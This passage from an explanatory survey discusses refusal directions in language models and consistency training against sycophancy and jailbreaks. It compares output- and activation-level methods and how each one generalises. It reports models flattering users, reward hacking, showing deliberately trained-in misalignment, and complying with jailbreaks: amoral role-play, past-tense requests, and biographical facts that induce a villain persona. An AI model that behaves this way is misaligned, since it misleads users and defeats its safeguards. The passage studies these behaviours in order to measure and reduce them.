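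*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. The directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Even so, strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, in about the same proportion whichever direction was used. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Cancelling the safety direction left roughly a third to a half of the refusals in the non-safety categories in place.

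Wang's result therefore means that the languages share at least one component that most safety refusals depend on. Other components could still differ by language, and methods that average over many prompts might miss them. Joad's results also suggest caution in interpreting tests that strengthen a direction. If many directions can produce refusals, then getting refusals in Tajik by strengthening an English direction shows that the model can refuse in Tajik, but not that it would normally use that direction to do so.

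Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined which of the two stages refusal training changes. They compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts before this training, which did not systematically improve the separation. In all 18 models, however, the training made the feed-forward blocks push the output more strongly towards refusal when a prompt was harmful. Refusal training therefore seems to act mainly on the second stage and to rely on the recognition of harm the model learned from general text. If that text included little Yoruba, better refusal training in English might strengthen the shared mechanism, but many harmful Yoruba requests might still not trigger it.

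## Training a model to be consistent

The experiments so far used invariance to evaluate interventions with another aim, such as changing a fact or teaching a model to refuse. Consistency training teaches the model invariance itself, so passing tests on the variations used in training is no longer evidence of a deeper change.

Most of this work concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when the view is wrong. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 + 2?" may choose 5 if 5 is option (A) and the user adds "I like answer (A)". Pres and colleagues classify this as a failure of invariance, because the remark doesn't change the question.

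### Matching outputs and matching activations

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed an output-level method that needs no answer key:

1. Put the plain question to the model and keep its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark by the user in favour of a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give its answer from step 1 to the question with the cue.

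Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a method of their own that trains activations instead. Write *x* for the plain prompt and *x′* for the prompt with the cue. Output-level training minimises

−Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the model's original answer to *x*. Activation-level training minimises the average, over layers *l* and token positions *t*, of

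‖h_θ,t,l(x′) − h₀,t,l(x)‖².

Here *h_θ* is the activation in the model being trained, and *h₀* is the activation in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the run of tokens that both prompts end with, because training on all tokens was unstable. If the cue comes before the question, those tokens include the whole question. This training uses only prompts, with no examples of good answers.

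Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on plain multiple-choice questions, then copied them into the model while it processed the same questions with a wrong suggestion added. The model avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without the substitution. Substituting activations at a single layer gave 65 percent. Full substitution simulates perfect activation-level training because it reduces the distance between the two sets of activations to zero. Actual training brought the same model to 64 percent, achieving about 40 percent of the gain from full substitution.

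### Results on suggestions and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained five models to avoid sycophancy and, separately, to resist jailbreaks such as instructions to play an amoral character. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model resisted a wrong suggestion and the percentage of harmful requests it fulfilled on ClearHarm, one of two jailbreak tests.

| Model | Resisted suggestion: original | Output training | Activation training | Fulfilled harmful request: original | Output training | Activation training |
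|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

On sycophancy, the two methods came within 2.5 points of each other on every Gemma model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was much less sycophantic to begin with, activation-level training gained only 0.7 points, which could be chance. Flash's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3 to 89.1 percent when Irpan and colleagues used its own answers as training targets, and to 66.4 percent when they used answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

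Irpan and colleagues say the user's suggestion was wrong in both training and testing. A model that had learned to avoid whatever the user suggests would therefore also have scored well. Chua and colleagues had picked the suggested option at random to prevent this, so it was sometimes right.

Output-level training was clearly better against jailbreaks than activation-level training, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, Flash answered 98.1 percent before training, 73.1 percent after output-level training and 95.2 percent after activation-level training. The training set contained only requests that the model had refused in plain form but fulfilled in manipulated form, so every target answer was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would reduce this side effect. Retraining on past-tense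 requests had a similar side effect.

The jailbreak tests included both manipulations from the training set and new ones, and the paper reports a single figure for the two together. The fall from 67.8 to 2.9 percent therefore can't show how far Flash's training generalized to the new ones.

### Similar behaviour from different internal changes

Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while they trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. The activation distance rose during output-level training, and activation-level training did not meaningfully lower the output loss. Each method should have lowered the other's loss if both had produced the same internal change. The two trained models still resisted wrong suggestions almost equally often, 74.0 and 73.3 percent of the time, so those scores alone would not have revealed the internal difference.

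This doesn't mean the output-trained model changed less deeply. The activation loss is a squared distance that counts every difference in the activations, including those that don't affect the answer. Output-level training could have removed the suggestion's influence on the answer while changing much else. The loss also measures distance to the *original* model, so a change that affected plain and cued prompts equally would raise it too. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of training change the model differently, but it can't show which change, if either, reached a concept such as "the user's opinion is not evidence".

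Flash also responded differently to jailbreaks after activation-level training, more often explaining its refusals or playing the requested character while withholding the harmful content. Applying both losses together gave about the same results as output-level training alone, but the activation loss had a very small weight, so it may have contributed almost nothing.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other points in the network. One of their two new methods matches activity inside the feed-forward blocks, and the other matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Training on any of the three internal targets also lowered the losses for the other two, while output-level training mainly lowered its own.

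They then measured how each method had shifted the activations of Gemma 3 4B. In the middle of the network, the shifts from the three internal methods had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another, while the shift from output-level training was almost perpendicular to them. In deeper layers, the output-level shift pointed partly the opposite way. Copying one late-layer activation from the activation-trained model into the original model recovered 78 percent of the gain on questions where training had corrected a sycophantic answer.

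This is weaker support for Irpan's result than it appears, because output-level training had failed on this model. Gautam and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 52.0 points before output-level training and 52.4 after it. Activation-level training cut it to 0.1. A method that leaves the behaviour unchanged would naturally shift the activations in a different direction from methods that nearly eliminate it, so the comparison can't show that different internal changes produce equal invariance. Irpan's experiment, in which both methods worked, remains the better evidence. It is unclear why output-level training worked on Gemma 3 4B in one study but not the other, though the studies differed in their training setups, including which weights they adjusted.

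### Faults that are already consistent

Both methods use the model's behaviour on the plain prompt as the standard, and neither loss measures whether that behaviour is good. Suppose a model shows some fault on 10 percent of plain prompts and 50 percent of prompts with a cue. Perfect consistency training would lower the rate on cued prompts to 10 percent. If the fault appeared on 60 percent of plain prompts, the same training would raise the rate on cued prompts from 50 to 60 percent. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their jailbreak data to prevent this.

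Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model is already faulty. They deliberately trained faults into models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and then applied seven consistency methods. These are the average changes in the rate of each fault for the two methods from Irpan's study, on models of up to 20 billion parameters:

| Fault | Output training (points) | Activation training (points) |
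|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on irrelevant details in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The improvements on the first two faults appeared in at least 19 of 20 runs. Activation-level training reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. Output-level training reduced it in 7 of 20, a split that could be due to chance, so the evidence that output-level training entrenches sycophancy is weaker than it appears from the average.

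Africa and Mani attribute the contrast to how stable each fault is. Reward hacking takes many forms and depends on details of the task, so a model often does it on some versions of a prompt and not others, and training the answers to match tends to remove it. Agreeing with the user is a single strategy that works almost everywhere. Consistency training doesn't remove a fault that is already consistent, and can strengthen it.

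To support this, they had an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produce training answers to the same prompts. The two models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where the answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models, while the account concerns whether one model keeps its fault when the prompt changes. A more direct test would be to measure that for each fault before training and check whether it predicts the direction of the change.

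The account also does not fully explain sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that their sycophantic models' answers to plain prompts were often already sycophantic. But their example of a plain prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which includes no opinion for the model to agree with. The model might still have answered in a flattering style, and training on such answers might have strengthened the habit.

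The five other methods train a model on its own selected or revised answers. One of them, in which the model revises its own draft, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. As a control, Africa and Mani trained the model on its first answers, without selection or revision. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points but sycophancy by only 0.7. Simply retraining a model on its own output can therefore weaken an unstable fault, which may explain some of the apparent benefit of consistency.

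These results conflict with Irpan's less than they seem to, because Irpan's models usually answered plain questions without sycophancy, and consistency training extended that behavior to other prompts. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and changed it by −0.2 points in the corresponding instruction-trained models. The danger is thus greatest when a developer applies consistency training before other training has dealt with sycophancy. A test of invariance would miss the problem, because a model that is sycophantic in every wording would pass.

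### Holding out kinds of variation

Many evaluations of consistency training use new questions but the same kind of variation as the training. The results get worse as the test moves further from the trained cue:

| How the test differed from the training | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, same cue | Chua and colleagues | The cue's effect fell by 86 percent |
| Eight other kinds of cue | Chua and colleagues | The effect fell by 37 percent on average |
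| Users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy | Gautam and colleagues | Activation-level training lowered agreement from about 90 to 80 percent, where 50 percent would mean no sycophancy |

The 37 percent includes an effect unrelated to consistency. Chua and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own answers to plain questions, without any cues, and this reduced the effect of the eight other cues by 12 percent. The reduction also varied widely between cues. Training against suggested answers cut the effect of a wrongly answered example in the prompt from 36 to 10 points, but the effect of a flawed argument only from 67 to 59. Swapping the order of two options changed the model's verdict 49 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent before training. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training teaches the model to ignore a piece of text, and swapping the options adds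 no text.

Across Gautam's five models, activation-level training cut the trained behaviour, the effect of a suggested answer on MMLU questions, by 97 percent. The same training removed only about a quarter of the excess agreement on the opinion questions (last row of the table). Both tests are called tests of sycophancy, but the training evidently didn't reach whatever they have in common.

The training can fail when the cue changes position. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models with four methods on the same data, always placing the cue before the question. They counted how often a wrong cue overturned an answer that the model had got right without it. With the cue at the start, every method removed 80 to 100 percent of these errors. With the cue after the answer options, the methods that match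 activations or attention removed only 14 to 28 percent. New wordings of the cue, placed before the options, lost about as much influence as the wordings used in training, so a test that only reworded the cue would have missed this failure.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that carry a cue to the model's answer. Resetting these heads to the values they have on the plain prompt corrected 60 to 91 percent of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. Consistency training had therefore left the mechanism in place. However, most of the remaining errors involved kinds of cue that the training had omitted, so the result is better evidence about the cases where training failed than about how the models resist the trained cue.

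Consistency training can also transfer very well. Gautam and colleagues studied an attack that puts harmless biographical facts about a person into the prompt until the model starts answering as that person. Given 32 facts about a tyrant or villain, a Gemma model took on that person's identity 93 percent of the time. After output-level training on facts about Hitler alone, it took on none of the 44 identities in the test. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, so the model had learned a rule about biographical facts in general rather than about one person. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so showing a broader change would require inducing a persona in a different way.

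In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained a model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, then tested it on this persona attack. A judge scored how well the answers fitted human values, from 0 to 100. After training, the average score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the biographical facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. If the researchers had tested only the first position, the training would have looked like a general improvement.

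A fair test of consistency training therefore has to use kinds of variation that were left out of the training, not just new questions or sentences. If the training added a user's suggestion at the start of the prompt, the test could move the suggestion, replace it with a misleading example, or reorder the options. Similarly, activation-level training directly rewards matching activations, so a close match on the trained prompts shows only that the optimisation worked. Song's audit of unlearned models likewise lost its value once the audit score became part of the training.

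### Scoring consistency and correctness separately

A held-out cue is still not enough if any answer that stays the same counts as a success. Gupta and colleagues found this problem with a fourth method, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it. After this training, Gemma 2 2B answered D to 54 percent of plain questions. A model that strongly favours D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C, whether or not it has learned anything about suggestions. When Gupta and colleagues left out the questions whose right answer was the model's favourite letter, and counted every wrong answer as a failure, the method removed only 18 percent of the errors for cues just after the options, compared with 36 percent for output-level training. This is a milder form of the constant-answer problem that Elazar and colleagues met in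 2021.

Training a model to be consistent can also make it less likely to follow correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without help and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about the same for each. Tests that use only wrong suggestions can't detect the drop for correct ones.

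Whether the loss is a fault depends on whether the model had good reason to trust the suggestion. A bare "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason to choose B, and a model that doesn't know the answer has no obvious way to tell whether the suggestion is correct. The suggestion was wrong on 80 percent of the training questions, so ignoring it was a sensible policy. The same policy would be harmful if the model also ignored a user who corrects a real mistake and explains why. A contrast item for sycophancy would therefore add good evidence to the user's remark, so that the right behaviour is to change the answer.

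*Treat Bias as Noise* tries to avoid the problem through the training data. Its method makes each cue equally likely to support the right answer or a wrong one, penalises errors that follow the cue, and gives no reward for agreeing with a correct cue. On two small Qwen models, this improved accuracy when the cue was wrong and preserved it when the cue was right. Unlike Chua's method, it requires known correct answers. Gupta and colleagues tried to add similar information to output-level training by making the target answers depend on whether the cue was correct, but this mostly weakened resistance to wrong cues.

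Pres and colleagues make the broadest case for training on consistency. They trace sycophancy, like incomplete factual edits, to objectives that score each answer separately. It is often easier to judge whether two answers fit together than to write the right answer to either, so a language model could supply the judgements on a large scale. One of the objectives they propose is to maximise

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)],

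where *L* is an ordinary training objective tied to correct answers or rewards, φ is 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets the weight of consistency. The first term is there to rule out degenerate solutions. Without it, a model could satisfy φ by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. Pres and colleagues don't ask for perfect consistency, and they cite Africa and Mani's finding on sycophancy. A sum can rise while one of its terms falls, however, so a developer who trains on both terms still needs to report them separately.

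They also hope that consistency training will generalise as instruction training did, so that a model trained on some consistency relations comes to respect others. The evidence is mixed, and the variety of the training material seems to matter. Chua and colleagues used 64 wordings of the user's suggestion, added a negated version and varied its place in the prompt. When they trained on only one wording, the average reduction for the eight other cues was 20 percent instead of 37, not far above the 12 percent from training without any cues. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes related methods that train on many formulations of a task, or penalise a model when its output differs between them. Training on more kinds of variation may well produce a more general change, but it leaves fewer kinds with which to test that change.
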